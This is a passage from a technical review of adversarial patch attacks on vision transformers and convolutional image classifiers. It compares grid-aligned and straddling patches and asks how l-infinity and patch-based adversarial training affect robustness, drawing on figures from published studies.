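Data augmentation explained the difference. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised ResNet-50 to 49.1 percent by itself. Adding RandAug, which applies random distortions, brought ResNet-50 to 52.4 percent, ahead of DeiT-small. ResNet-50 also stayed ahead with ten patches, at 34.5 percent compared with 28.9 percent for DeiT-small. A network trained on images containing rectangles from other images presumably learns not to depend on any one part of an image.

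Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust to patches than convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues find that transformers are less robust, but the two results are compatible because the attacks are so different. Bai and colleagues took their patches from a fixed dictionary of textures, so the attacker could not tune each pixel to the embedding weights. Such a patch may be closer to the natural corruptions that had little effect on DeiT than to a patch that captures attention. It is also much larger, covering 10 percent of the image, or almost 20 token cells.

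The finding matters most for comparisons between downloaded models. The official ResNet-50 in Fu and colleagues' test had a clean accuracy 3.4 points below DeiT-small's, a sign of the simpler training recipes that were standard for ResNets. If CutMix also helps against patches whose pixels the attacker sets freely, better training would have widened ResNet-50's lead in that test. The difference in training therefore probably doesn't explain DeiT-small's poor result.

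### Hybrid networks

Several designs combine features of convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some affect the attack by changing how pixels enter tokens, and others by changing how far one token's influence can spread.

LeViT passes the image through convolutional layers before its self-attention blocks. Their overlapping filters spread an aligned patch over neighbouring tokens, so the attacker no longer has sole control of one token. Gu and colleagues trained LeViT under their common settings and found that its robustness to one-cell patches fell between that of plain transformers and that of convolutional networks. Smoothing the attention weights made LeViT more robust, as it did for DeiT, which suggests that a patch can still capture attention after the convolutions.

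Including convolution in a model does not guarantee robustness to patches. Joshi and colleagues tested three hybrids, called ConvViT, which they say still build tokens from non-overlapping cells. The base, small and tiny versions kept 26.4, 10.6 and 4.0 percent accuracy, among the lowest scores in the table. This fits the idea that overlap at the input protects LeViT, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish it.

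XCiT uses overlapping convolutions at the input and computes attention between feature channels instead of tokens, so no single token has an attention weight that an attacker could push towards 1. Of the three networks with standard training that Croce and Hein attacked, XCiT-small was the most robust, with 4.1 percent accuracy against the more effective of the two patch placements. They take this as evidence that transformer-like networks are not necessarily more vulnerable than ResNets. However, the margin over ResNet-50 is only 29 images in 1,000, and the two networks were trained differently.

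ConvNeXt divides its input into separate squares but has no attention. In Joshi and colleagues' test, the base model of ConvNeXt V2 kept 64.5 percent accuracy, 5 points more than the plain ViT. As with MLP-Mixer, separate squares without attention did not make it especially vulnerable. The usual comparison of aligned and straddling patches would not test the effect of ConvNeXt's own grid, because both placements line up with its 4-pixel squares. Testing that would require shifting the patch by one, two or three pixels.

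### Why Swin looks strong in one test and weak in another

Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust as the convolutional networks they compared it with. In Joshi and colleagues' table, its accuracy was 69 to 73 percent, higher than that of almost every other model. But in *Random Position Adversarial Patch*, a 48-pixel patch made Swin-B predict the attacker's chosen class about nine times as often as it did ViT-B/16.

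The good results come from small patches, each computed for one image and one known cell. Gu and colleagues suggest that such a patch can't take over Swin's attention because each token attends only to a local window. In the first layers, this window spans 28 by 28 pixels, so a token can't attend to most of the image. Swin also averages its final tokens instead of using a class token, which removes the single target available to an attacker in a plain ViT. Consistent with this explanation, smoothing the attention weights barely improved Swin.

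The poor result comes from universal patches at least nine times as large, which had to produce one particular class at random positions on any image. ViT's coarse grid may make this attack harder, because a patch at an unknown position can have 256 different offsets from the grid of 16-pixel cells, compared with only 16 for Swin's 4-pixel cells. A single pattern should be easier to find when it has to work at fewer offsets. Swin later merges tokens into coarser grids, so its finer initial grid helps the attacker less than the difference in offsets would suggest.

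*Random Position Adversarial Patch* offers another explanation, that Swin relies more on low-level features such as local texture, which a patch can easily supply. The test can't distinguish the two explanations. It also includes no convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether Swin behaves like one under large universal patches. Training may also contribute, since Gu and colleagues trained their own models and this test used downloaded weights. Running both attacks on the same copies of Swin, ViT and ResNet would separate the effect of the attack from that of the training.

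Joshi and colleagues retrained Swin with different window shifts to find which part of the network protects it. Against patches of 16 pixels, accuracy was 33.5 percent with no shift, 36.2 percent with a shift of one, 42.5 percent with two and 38.1 percent with three. They interpret the shift as an overlap between neighbouring tokens and conclude that overlap increases robustness. However, the shift in Swin moves the attention windows, while the input cells remain separate. The results therefore support a benefit from letting information cross window borders, but provide little evidence about overlapping cells.

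### Tests of newer models

Recent studies include stronger backbones but do not control alignment. Kimhi and colleagues tested five architectures, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and used automatically generated object outlines to decide where to put the patch. This raised success rates by 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement, without any gradient from the attacked network. Even an attacker who knows little about the network can evidently exploit the patch's position in the picture.

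Cools and colleagues report that DINOv3, a 2025 model trained on images without labels, missed people in 65.17 percent of cases under their large, randomly placed patches. That figure includes people the model would have missed without a patch. One of their tables shows that the fine-tuned model missed about 31 percent of people before the attack. A second table gives its clean accuracy as 94.2 percent instead of 81.0, so it is uncertain how many of the misses the patch caused. They report no attack success rate for a convolutional network.

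*Seeing Isn't Believing* tested patches of 32 and 64 pixels on models that include ViT-L/14, a large transformer with 14-pixel cells. Neither size is a multiple of 14, so neither patch could have all its edges on that model's grid. A 32-pixel patch completely covers between one and four cells, depending on its offset from the grid, but the published comparison distinguishes positions only by their location in the image.

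## Transformers trained on small changes to every pixel, then tested with patches

Croce and Hein repeated their comparison of aligned and straddling patches on models trained on images with small changes to every pixel (ℓ∞-trained models). None of these models was trained on adversarial patches, so the experiment can't show whether training on patches in one placement protects against patches in the other. It is still the closest controlled evidence on how adversarial training changes the effect of alignment.

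### Why ℓ∞ training might help against patches

A rough estimate shows how protection against one attack could carry over to the other. Let gₖ be the slope of the loss with respect to colour value k, and suppose that the loss changes in a straight line as the pixels change. At the usual bound of 4/255, the strongest ℓ∞ attack then raises the loss by

(4/255) × sum of |gₖ| over the whole image

A patch attacker who starts from mid-grey pixels can move each value by half its range, which raises the loss by

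(1/2) × sum of |gₖ| over the patch

A patch and a small change to every pixel have equal effect when the patch region holds 3.1 percent of the total slope. A one-cell patch covers 0.5 percent of the image, so its region must hold about six times as much of the slope as it would if the slope were spread evenly. ℓ∞ training pushes the network to keep the total slope small, which also limits what an average patch can do.

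This protection is incomplete. ℓ∞ training limits the total slope but not how it is distributed, so a small region can still hold a large share of it. The straight-line assumption also fails for changes as large as those in a patch. During ℓ∞ training, the attacker slightly changes all 196 tokens of a vision transformer but never completely replaces the content of any. The training allows neither aligned nor straddling patches, so there is no obvious reason for it to protect better against one than the other.

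Early tests on convolutional networks found that ℓ∞ adversarial training gave limited protection against patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, attacked ℓ∞-trained face recognition networks with adversarial eyeglass frames that covered 6.5 percent of the pixels. Strong versions of the attack reduced even the best network's accuracy to below 40 percent. In tests with stickers on stop signs, the best network's accuracy stayed below 50 percent, and most networks were at best slightly more robust than one without adversarial training.

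The networks were much more robust to the ℓ∞ attacks they had trained on. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik therefore blamed the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than a failure to learn from the training.

### Aligned and straddling patches after training

Croce and Hein searched for patch positions with the same two-stage method they used on the ordinary models, with 16-pixel patches and 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the attacker can use whichever placement works.

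| ℓ∞-trained model | No attack | Aligned | Straddling | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 66.4 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-small | 72.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

All three networks became more robust. DeiT-small improved most, from zero to 21.4 percent, and overtook XCiT-small, which had been the most robust of the three under ordinary training. But the patches still made DeiT-small misclassify about two thirds of the images it classified correctly without an attack.

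Aligned patches reached much higher losses than straddling ones on the ordinary DeiT-small, but this advantage disappeared on the ℓ∞-trained version. In all three trained networks, the loss was highest where the patch covered features that identify the class, so maps of the loss at each patch position roughly traced the important parts of the object.

One possible explanation is that ℓ∞ training makes a network less sensitive to fine pixel patterns, so an attacker's patch has to resemble a real feature of another class. Such features extend smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so their effect should depend less on where the cell boundaries fall.

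Attention may also become harder for a patch to capture. Croce and Hein compared the class token's attention in the last block on images without patches. In the ordinary DeiT-small, the maps were mostly sparse and similar across heads. In the adversarially trained model, different heads attended to different parts of the image. If a patch has to mislead several heads that respond to different features, full control of one token may help an attacker less. The maps don't test this directly because they don't show attention under a patch attack or in the early layers.

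### Images that fall to only one placement

Each network's three accuracy figures also show how often only one of the two patch placements succeeded. On DeiT-small, 247 images survived the aligned attack, 225 survived the straddling attack and 214 survived both. So only the straddling attack succeeded on 33 images (247 − 214), and only the aligned attack succeeded on 11 (225 − 214). The table gives these counts for all three networks. Its last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each image on which only one attack succeeded were equally likely to be misclassified under either. Croce and Hein do not report these counts or probabilities.

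| ℓ∞-trained model | Fell only to straddling | Fell only to aligned | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 33 | 11 | 0.1% |
| XCiT-small | 17 | 14 | 72% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 29 | 0.1% |

Croce and Hein see "no clear trend" between the two placements, and there is none across architectures. Straddling patches do better on DeiT-small, aligned patches do better on ResNet-50, and XCiT-small shows almost no difference. But within DeiT-small and ResNet-50, the differences are too lopsided to come from the choice of images alone.

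ResNet-50 has no token grid, yet the placements differ by 2.1 percentage points on it, almost as much as the 2.2 points on DeiT-small. Something other than token cells can therefore produce a difference of this size, which makes the DeiT-small result harder to interpret.

The attacker could try 196 aligned positions but only 169 straddling ones, which favours aligned patches on every network. This may explain part of the ResNet-50 result, but on DeiT-small the straddling patches still did better with fewer attempts.

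Border coverage is a weaker candidate explanation. Aligned patches can cover the outer eight pixels of the image, or 14 percent of its area, while straddling patches never reach them. This would help aligned patches if an important feature lay there. But most important features are probably further in, and ordinary ResNets are least vulnerable near the edge.

The attack may also have failed to find patches that would have worked. If it failed at random, about equally often for both placements, the failures would add images to both columns and wouldn't create a split of 29 to 8. They could explain the split only if the optimisation were systematically less successful for straddling patches on this network. Running the aligned attack twice from different random starts would show how many images change outcome by chance.

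ResNet-50 also has a coarse grid deeper in the network. One of its later stages represents a 224-pixel image as 14 by 14 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart in each direction. Aligned and straddling patches fall differently on this grid, but any effect should be weak because the filters before that stage overlap heavily.

The position of the patch relative to the object could matter on all three networks. When the loss peaks on small features, moving the patch by eight pixels can determine whether it covers the right one. Each placement allows some positions that the other does not, so even without a grid, the attack would succeed on some images with only one of the two placements. This is consistent with the totals, which were 37 such images on ResNet-50, 44 on DeiT-small and 31 on XCiT-small.

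If the unknown cause favoured aligned patches by the same 21 images on DeiT-small as on ResNet-50, the token grid would have to favour straddling patches by 43 images to produce the observed result. There is no evidence that the cause affects both networks equally, so the figure of 43 is only an illustration. The data do show that an attacker who can search over positions gains nothing by aligning a patch with the grid of this ℓ∞-trained DeiT-small.

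### Which architectures resist patches better

Croce and Hein tested four more ℓ∞-trained networks with the same patch attack and with two other attacks that no model had been trained on. One changes up to 100 pixels anywhere in the image, and the other changes a two-pixel-wide frame around its edge. The patch column gives accuracy when the attacker can use either placement.

| ℓ∞-trained model | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Patch | 100 pixels | Frame |
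|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 70.7 | 46.2 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-small | 66.4 | 35.6 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-small | 72.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 44.0 | 17.1 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2 | 38.2 | 16.4 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 36.7 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 14.5 | 5.7 | 19.7 |

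ConvNeXt-tiny and DeiT-small are almost equally robust to patches: they differ by five images in 1,000. ConvNeXt has no attention, so a network doesn't need attention to reach this level of robustness.

Robustness to the ℓ∞ attack is a poor predictor of robustness to patches. The modified ResNet-50 has separate input squares and a different type of convolution in its later layers. It scored 7.3 points higher than the retrained ResNet-50 against the ℓ∞ attack but only 0.8 points higher against patches. DeiT-small has the lowest ℓ∞ accuracy in the table but the second-highest patch accuracy.

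The frame attack tests the effect of controlling only part of many tokens. The frame contains 1,776 pixels, about seven times as many as the patch, and overlaps all 52 token cells along the edge of a DeiT image. It fills only an eighth of each cell, except at the corners. DeiT-small was the most accurate network under this attack, so the frame did no more damage to this transformer than to the convolutional networks.

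The comparison between DeiT-small and the first ResNet-50 looks well controlled. Bai and colleagues trained both for 100 epochs against a single-step attack at 4/255. They also replaced ResNet-50's usual ReLU activation function with GELU, which DeiT uses. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong ℓ∞ attacks, from 26.41 to 35.51 percent, almost the same as DeiT-small's 35.50 percent.

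But Bai and colleagues trained the two models with different data augmentation. For DeiT-small, they used RandAug, MixUp and CutMix, increasing their strength gradually over the first ten epochs to keep training from collapsing. They left this augmentation out for ResNet-50 because it made adversarial training unstable. CutMix alone had made an ordinary ResNet-50 much more robust to texture patches, so augmentation could explain some or all of DeiT-small's seven-point lead.

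However, this level of patch robustness doesn't require heavy augmentation. Croce and Hein trained ConvNeXt-tiny themselves and considered such augmentation unnecessary for adversarial training. They also retrained ResNet-50 with the same general recipe, and ConvNeXt-tiny scored 5.6 points higher. This comparison is better evidence that architecture affects robustness, although both networks are convolutional.

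The two versions of ResNet-50, trained with different recipes, had the same ℓ∞ accuracy but differed by 1.8 points against patches and 4.6 points against frames. A second DeiT-small trained with a different recipe might therefore also have a different gap between aligned and straddling patches.

### The opposite ranking in Patch-Fool

Fu and colleagues also attacked ℓ∞-trained models. They trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training, which uses a single attack step from a random starting point, then attacked one to four whole token cells in each of 2,500 images. The transformer, DeiT-tiny, did worse than ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in percent.

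| Cells attacked | DeiT-tiny, trained at 2/255 | DeiT-tiny, trained at 4/255 | ResNet-18, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.43 | 66.35 | 60.13 |
| 1 | 19.75 | 22.48 | 23.48 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 6.25 | 11.58 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 2.64 | 6.09 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 2.69 |

With one cell under attack, the two networks trained at 4/255 differ by about 25 images, which is within sampling error. The gap was almost nine points before adversarial training, so training nearly removed the transformer's disadvantage. With two cells under attack, ResNet-18 leads by 5.3 points, or about 133 images, which is too large a gap to attribute to sampling error. Fu and colleagues conclude that DeiT-tiny remains the more vulnerable network.

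The results for two or more cells don't contradict Croce and Hein, who tested only single patches. An ℓ∞-trained transformer may withstand one bad token fairly well but fail quickly with several. The results do conflict for a single aligned patch. Croce and Hein's DeiT-small led ResNet-50 by 9.4 points, while DeiT-tiny at best tied with ResNet-18.

Accuracy on clean images can't explain the conflict. DeiT-tiny was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images but did no better under attack, while DeiT-small was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but did much better under attack.

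The available evidence gives little support to model size as a possible explanation. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) used fast adversarial training on three sizes of ViT at 4/255. Under a 100-step ℓ∞ attack, the tiny model kept 31.2 percent accuracy, the small model 33.8 and the base model 33.4. The tiny model was therefore only slightly weaker than the small one against the attack it trained on, but the paper includes no patch tests.

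If size explains the convolutional results, larger ResNets should be weaker against patches, but the evidence for this is mixed. ResNet-18 kept 23.48 percent accuracy against one patch, while the larger and more accurate ResNet-50 kept 15.3 percent against aligned patches. In Croce and Hein's table, the even larger WideResNet-50-2 did slightly better than ResNet-50.

The attacks differ far more than the models do. Fu and colleagues ran 250 steps at one chosen cell, while Croce and Hein's search took roughly 22,600 steps per image for the aligned patches alone.

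Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the ResNets, which this stronger attack seems to have hurt most. In Fu and colleagues' test, ResNet-18 was still right on 39 percent of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, and DeiT-tiny on 34 percent. In Croce and Hein's test with aligned patches, the figures were 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 37 percent for DeiT-small.

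The choice of position is a plausible reason. Under ordinary training, attacking a well-chosen cell lowered the accuracy of ResNets much more than that of DeiT models. Fu and colleagues attacked the cell that seemed most influential, which isn't always the one where an attack does the most damage. If vulnerability varies more across positions on a ResNet than on a DeiT, searching dozens of positions should lower the ResNet's accuracy more.

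Fu and colleagues' attack also included an attention term that has no equivalent for ResNets. On the ordinary DeiT-base, this term lowered accuracy by about three points with one cell and by only 0.3 points with two. A three-point effect would be enough to reverse the one-point gap between the trained networks, but the term probably doesn't explain the gap with two cells. Running both attacks on both pairs of networks would show whether the models or the attacks cause the conflict.

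### Patch tests of newer models

Many recent patch studies, including *STRAP-ViT*, attack ordinary pretrained transformers. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also tested patches on ordinary versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. They optimised a universal patch on a pool of 64 image encoders and applied it to others. Across eight datasets, it succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases on average, compared with 49.9 percent for a patch optimised on a pool of 16. The attacker therefore didn't need the target encoder's gradients, but these results don't show whether ℓ∞ training would have helped.

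Kimhi and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and their results suggest that patch size matters. They pasted three published universal patches at random positions. Adversarial training roughly halved the fooling rate of the 25-pixel versions, from 18 or 19 percent to between 9 and 11 percent. At 50 pixels, it lowered the rate by 3 to 12 points, depending on the patch. Placing the larger patches on the object instead of at random raised their fooling rate on the adversarially trained network by 3 to 6 points, which fits the loss maps that peak on class features. The patches came from other networks, so an attack optimised for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would probably fool it more often.

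Better ℓ∞ training doesn't necessarily bring better protection against concentrated changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a small ViT that reached 44.0 percent accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 36.6 percent for Bai and colleagues' small transformer. They also tested ℓ₁ attacks, though not patches. ℓ₁ attacks limit the sum of all changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values. Against these attacks, the newer model was less accurate, at 15.1 percent compared with 21.8 percent.

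Singh and colleagues then replaced the separate token cells with a stack of overlapping convolutions and trained the model the same way. Accuracy rose from 44.0 to 48.1 percent against ℓ∞ attacks and from 15.1 to 26.7 percent against ℓ₁ attacks. Overlap at the input may therefore help an ℓ∞-trained transformer resist concentrated changes.

An earlier experiment on a ResNet had the opposite result. When Croce and Hein replaced its first layer, which processes overlapping regions of the image, with one that processes separate squares, accuracy against ℓ₂ attacks, which limit the sum of squared changes, rose from 16.7 to 35.4 percent. The effect of overlap evidently depends on the rest of the network and its training.

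The two small ViTs from Singh and colleagues would make a good test of alignment after ℓ∞ training. They share transformer blocks and much the same training, but only one cuts the image into separate cells. If straddling patches were more effective than aligned ones by the same amount on both models, the separate cells would not be the cause of the difference.

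## Training on patches: does one alignment carry over to the other?

No published experiment appears to have trained a vision transformer on adversarial patches in one alignment and then attacked it with patches in the other. We therefore don't know whether the protection carries over, or how a transformer compares with a convolutional network on placements that neither has trained on. The available evidence comes from convolutional networks and a few models with transformer components, all trained on patches.

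### Three sets of positions, three training problems

Patch training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and leave half of them unchanged.
2. For each of the other images, choose a patch position o from an allowed set A.
3. Hold the network's weights fixed and optimise the patch's pixels at that position for a few rounds.
4. Update the weights once to lower the loss on both halves of the batch.

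The even split follows Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. Write x ⊕ₒ p for image x with patch p pasted at position o. If training draws positions at random, the objective is

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ L(θ, x, y) + average over o in A of (max over p of L(θ, x ⊕ₒ p, y)) ]

If the attack also searches for the most damaging position, a maximum over o replaces the average over o.

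For a 16-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, A could contain the 196 aligned positions, the 169 straddling positions or all 43,681 positions. For a vision transformer, these are three different training problems. If A contains only aligned positions, every attack in training replaces one whole token cell and leaves the rest clean. If A contains only straddling positions, every attack changes one corner block in each of four neighbouring cells, so no cell loses more than a quarter of its pixels.

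The two kinds of attack can produce the same altered image only when the change stays inside a single 8 by 8 pixel corner of one cell. Lovisotto and colleagues found that patches of that size were much weaker than patches that filled a cell. Training on one placement therefore includes only the weakest attacks from the other.

Uniform sampling rarely selects either placement. With 128 patched images per batch, an exactly aligned patch appears about once every two batches. Failing on every aligned patch would add only 0.45 percentage points to a network's average failure rate, so this weakness would barely affect the training objective.

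Such a narrow failure is unlikely, because about 3.7 percent of all positions lie within one pixel of an aligned one on both axes, and a patch at any of these positions has at least 88 percent of its area in one cell. Training with a true maximum over all positions would cover both placements by definition, but no attack can search 43,681 positions for every training image.

### What placement does to a patch-trained ResNet

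Rao and colleagues ran the most detailed study of placement in patch training. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on 32 by 32 pixel images from CIFAR10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The patches were 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25 percent of the image, and always stayed outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so that they wouldn't hide the object.

The study compared four ways to place the patch during training. The first kept it at a fixed position near the top left corner, and the second placed it at random. The other two started at a random position and moved the patch two pixels at a time whenever a move raised the loss. One of these tried a single random direction per round, and the other tried all four. Two more networks served as baselines, one with ordinary training and one trained on randomly placed patches of random pixel values.

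The table converts the published error rates into accuracy, in percent. "Searched" means that the attacker tried all four directions in each round.

| Training | CIFAR10, no attack | Fixed | Random | Searched | GTSRB, no attack | Fixed | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Random pixel values | 90.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 20.1 |
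| Fixed position | 89.9 | 36.6 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| Random position | 90.9 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| Search, one direction | 91.3 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 92.4 | 89.6 |
| Search, four directions | 91.2 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 89.4 |

Patch training barely reduced accuracy on clean images, unlike typical ℓ∞ training. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with patches are so far from clean ones that training on patched images does not interfere with ordinary classification.

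Training at one position carried over poorly to others. On GTSRB, the network trained on patches at a fixed position kept 97.0 percent accuracy against patches at that position but only 14.4 percent against patches at random positions, which was lower than the accuracy of the network trained on random pixel values. A convolutional network, which has no token grid, can therefore also fail badly on positions it has not trained on.

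That drop overstates the failure, however. The ordinary network, which serves as a control, also fell from 87.5 to 4.6 percent between the same two tests, so patches at the fixed position were less effective even without the training. Fixed-position training removed 76 percent of the errors at its own position and 10 percent of those at random positions.

CIFAR10 gives a cleaner comparison because the ordinary network had almost no accuracy under attack at either placement. Training at the fixed position raised accuracy by 36.5 points there and by 17.9 points at random positions, so about half the gain carried over. The comparison still favours the fixed position, because each figure is the worst result over 33 restarts and a random-position attack can try a new position at every restart.

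Transfer in the other direction was much better. On CIFAR10, networks trained on patches at random or searched positions were more accurate against patches at the fixed position than the network trained for that position. Varying the placement evidently helped even against an attacker who used only one position.

Part of the advantage of searching came from extra computation. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 50 forward passes per training attack, random placement did best on CIFAR10, with 64.3 percent accuracy against the searching attacker, compared with 43.5 percent for four-direction search and 37.2 percent for one-direction search. On GTSRB, one-direction search still beat random placement, with 89.6 percent accuracy to 80.0 percent.

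They also mapped where patches ended up after a short search from 1,000 starting points. On the ordinary network, a patch could cause an error at nearly every permitted position. After patch training, successful patches clustered in a few places. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded on the example image for the network trained with four-direction search.

Each of those attempts lasted only ten rounds, and short attacks make patch-trained networks look more robust than they are. The CIFAR10 network trained with patches at random positions kept 83.2 percent accuracy against 50 rounds with three restarts, but only 42.8 percent against 1,000 rounds. The vulnerable area may therefore have shrunk less than the maps indicate.

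### Could a search stride follow the token grid?

Wu and colleagues had shown the limits of ℓ∞ training in tests with adversarial eyeglasses, and they proposed training on rectangles instead. Their method slides a grey rectangle across the image, finds the position where it raises the loss most, and then optimises the pixels there. To save time, the search moves the rectangle five pixels at a time on 224-pixel face images and two at a time on 32-pixel traffic signs. Both networks were convolutional, so there was no token grid for the stride to interact with.

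On a transformer it would matter. If token cells are P pixels wide and the search moves S pixels at a time, the number of different offsets it can reach on each axis is

offsets reached = P / gcd(P, S)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For 16-pixel cells:

| Stride (pixels) | Offsets reached per axis | Share of all 256 offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6% |
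| 16 | 1 | 0.4% |

A stride of five would happen to suit a transformer with 16-pixel cells, because it reaches every offset. A stride of 16 that starts at the image's edge would always put the patch's top left corner on a grid intersection. Someone who used the method to train a transformer against 16-pixel patches and chose that stride for speed would unintentionally cover only aligned positions.

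Alignment also depends on the size of the rectangle. The face experiments used rectangles of 70 by 70 and 100 by 50 pixels. None of these sides is a multiple of 16, so no position would align all four edges with a 16-pixel grid. A 70-pixel square fits a 14-pixel grid exactly, covering 25 cells, and would be aligned at nine of the 961 positions in the five-pixel search.

Wu and colleagues trained convolutional face recognition networks on rectangles placed at every fifth pixel, then tested them with patches at random positions and angles, so most test positions had not appeared in training. Against patches covering 10 percent of the image, the network trained on 100 by 50 rectangles kept 97.8 percent accuracy, compared with 41.2 percent for the ordinary network and 34.4 percent for an ℓ∞-trained one. The training therefore also protected this convolutional network against patches at positions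 between those used in training.

The test was lenient because it used universal patches aimed at a chosen class, which are weaker than patches made for a single image. Protection also faded for patches larger than those used in training, and accuracy fell to 24.2 percent when the patch covered 25 percent of the image.

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, argue that the best place for a grey rectangle need not be the best place for an optimised patch. This objection is stronger for transformers, because a grey rectangle shows how much the hidden part of the picture matters but reveals little about how well an optimised patch would capture attention at that offset from the grid.

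Li and Ji instead trained a generator network that outputs both the patch and its position for each image. The position can fall between pixels, with neighbouring values blended, so the gradient can be used to adjust the patch's position as well as its content. Their attack beat the grey-rectangle search by small margins on ImageNet. With patches covering 1 percent of the image, it succeeded 96.3 percent of the time, against 94.8 percent for the search. They report that training on these patches gave better protection than training on rectangles.

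It is uncertain whether such a generator would find aligned positions on a transformer. Blending neighbouring pixels smooths the fine detail that an optimised patch relies on, and if the patch has an advantage only at exact alignment, small moves could easily miss it.

### Patch-trained models that contain a transformer

Few studies have trained transformers on adversarial patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, count only a few early studies of patch training, all on image classifiers. Recent defences for vision transformers mostly work on the input or the tokens instead. *STRAP-ViT* alters suspicious tokens, and Khanal and colleagues filter the image before classifying it. Fu and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training protected less against attacks on whole cells than against ℓ∞ attacks, and they left better training to future work.

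The clearest example of a patch-trained transformer comes from robotics. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image encoder of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The training patches were 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-pixel image. Fine-tuning moved the encoder's output for an attacked image closer to the original encoder's output for the clean one, while keeping its output on clean images nearly unchanged. To vary the patches, the researchers reset the patch to random pixels every 1,000 iterations.

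The table gives percentage failure rates on simulated tasks, averaged over the benchmark's four task groups. UADA and UPA are earlier attacks that were not used in the fine-tuning.

| Patch | Original encoder | Patch-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Type used in training | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |

Patch training gave this transformer-based system some protection, including against patches made by other methods, and noise patches became almost harmless. The failure rate against the training attack fell to 39.4 percent on the Spatial tasks but only to 91.2 percent on the Long tasks.

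These results don't measure the effect of alignment. Xu and colleagues don't state where they placed the patches in training or in the tests. A 50-pixel patch can't have all its edges on a 14-pixel or 16-pixel grid, and on either grid it fully covers between four and nine cells. Every patch was therefore misaligned, but each gave the attacker full control of several tokens and partial control of others, so training would have covered both. The study included no convolutional encoder for comparison.

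*PBCAT* also includes DN-DETR, an object detector with a transformer, but DN-DETR first passes the image through a convolutional network, so overlapping filters process the patch before it reaches any token. During training, Li and colleagues chose patch positions at random around the centre of each object, split each patch into 64 squares, and kept the half with the largest gradients. They also added a faint ℓ∞ change to the whole image.

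The tests placed patches on people in photographs. The combined training raised DN-DETR's detection score from 2.4 to 56.3 out of 100, while ℓ∞ training alone raised it to 23.5. The score of Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, rose from 37.3 to 77.6 with the combined training. The tests did not vary the patches' offset from any grid, and the two detectors differ too much to tell from their scores whether transformer or convolutional detectors benefit more.

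Patch training cannot be assumed to carry over, as one result from the convolutional detector shows. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, it scored 35.4 against the test patches, slightly below the detector without this training. Adding the faint change to the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8. Training on patches alone may have failed because those patches could change each pixel by at most a quarter of its range, whereas a printed patch has no such limit.

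Two other studies trained vision transformers on altered token cells, though not on adversarial patches. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch Corruptions*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) looked for the cells where corruption did the most damage, corrupted them, and trained the network to produce similar features with and without the corruption. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) rearranged images in blocks whose size was a multiple of the token cell, so the contents of each cell stayed intact.

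Both methods follow the token grid, so they resemble aligned-only training, but neither involves an attacker who optimises pixels. That difference is important because, in Rao and colleagues' experiment, training on random pixel values left a ResNet with 0.3 percent accuracy against optimised patches on CIFAR10.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

Training only on patches aligned with the token grid might teach a transformer to give less weight to abnormal tokens. Gu and colleagues found that attention can already suppress naturally corrupted cells, and training could extend this to adversarial ones. A patch that straddles four cells might then avoid suppression, because it makes four tokens slightly abnormal instead of making one very abnormal.

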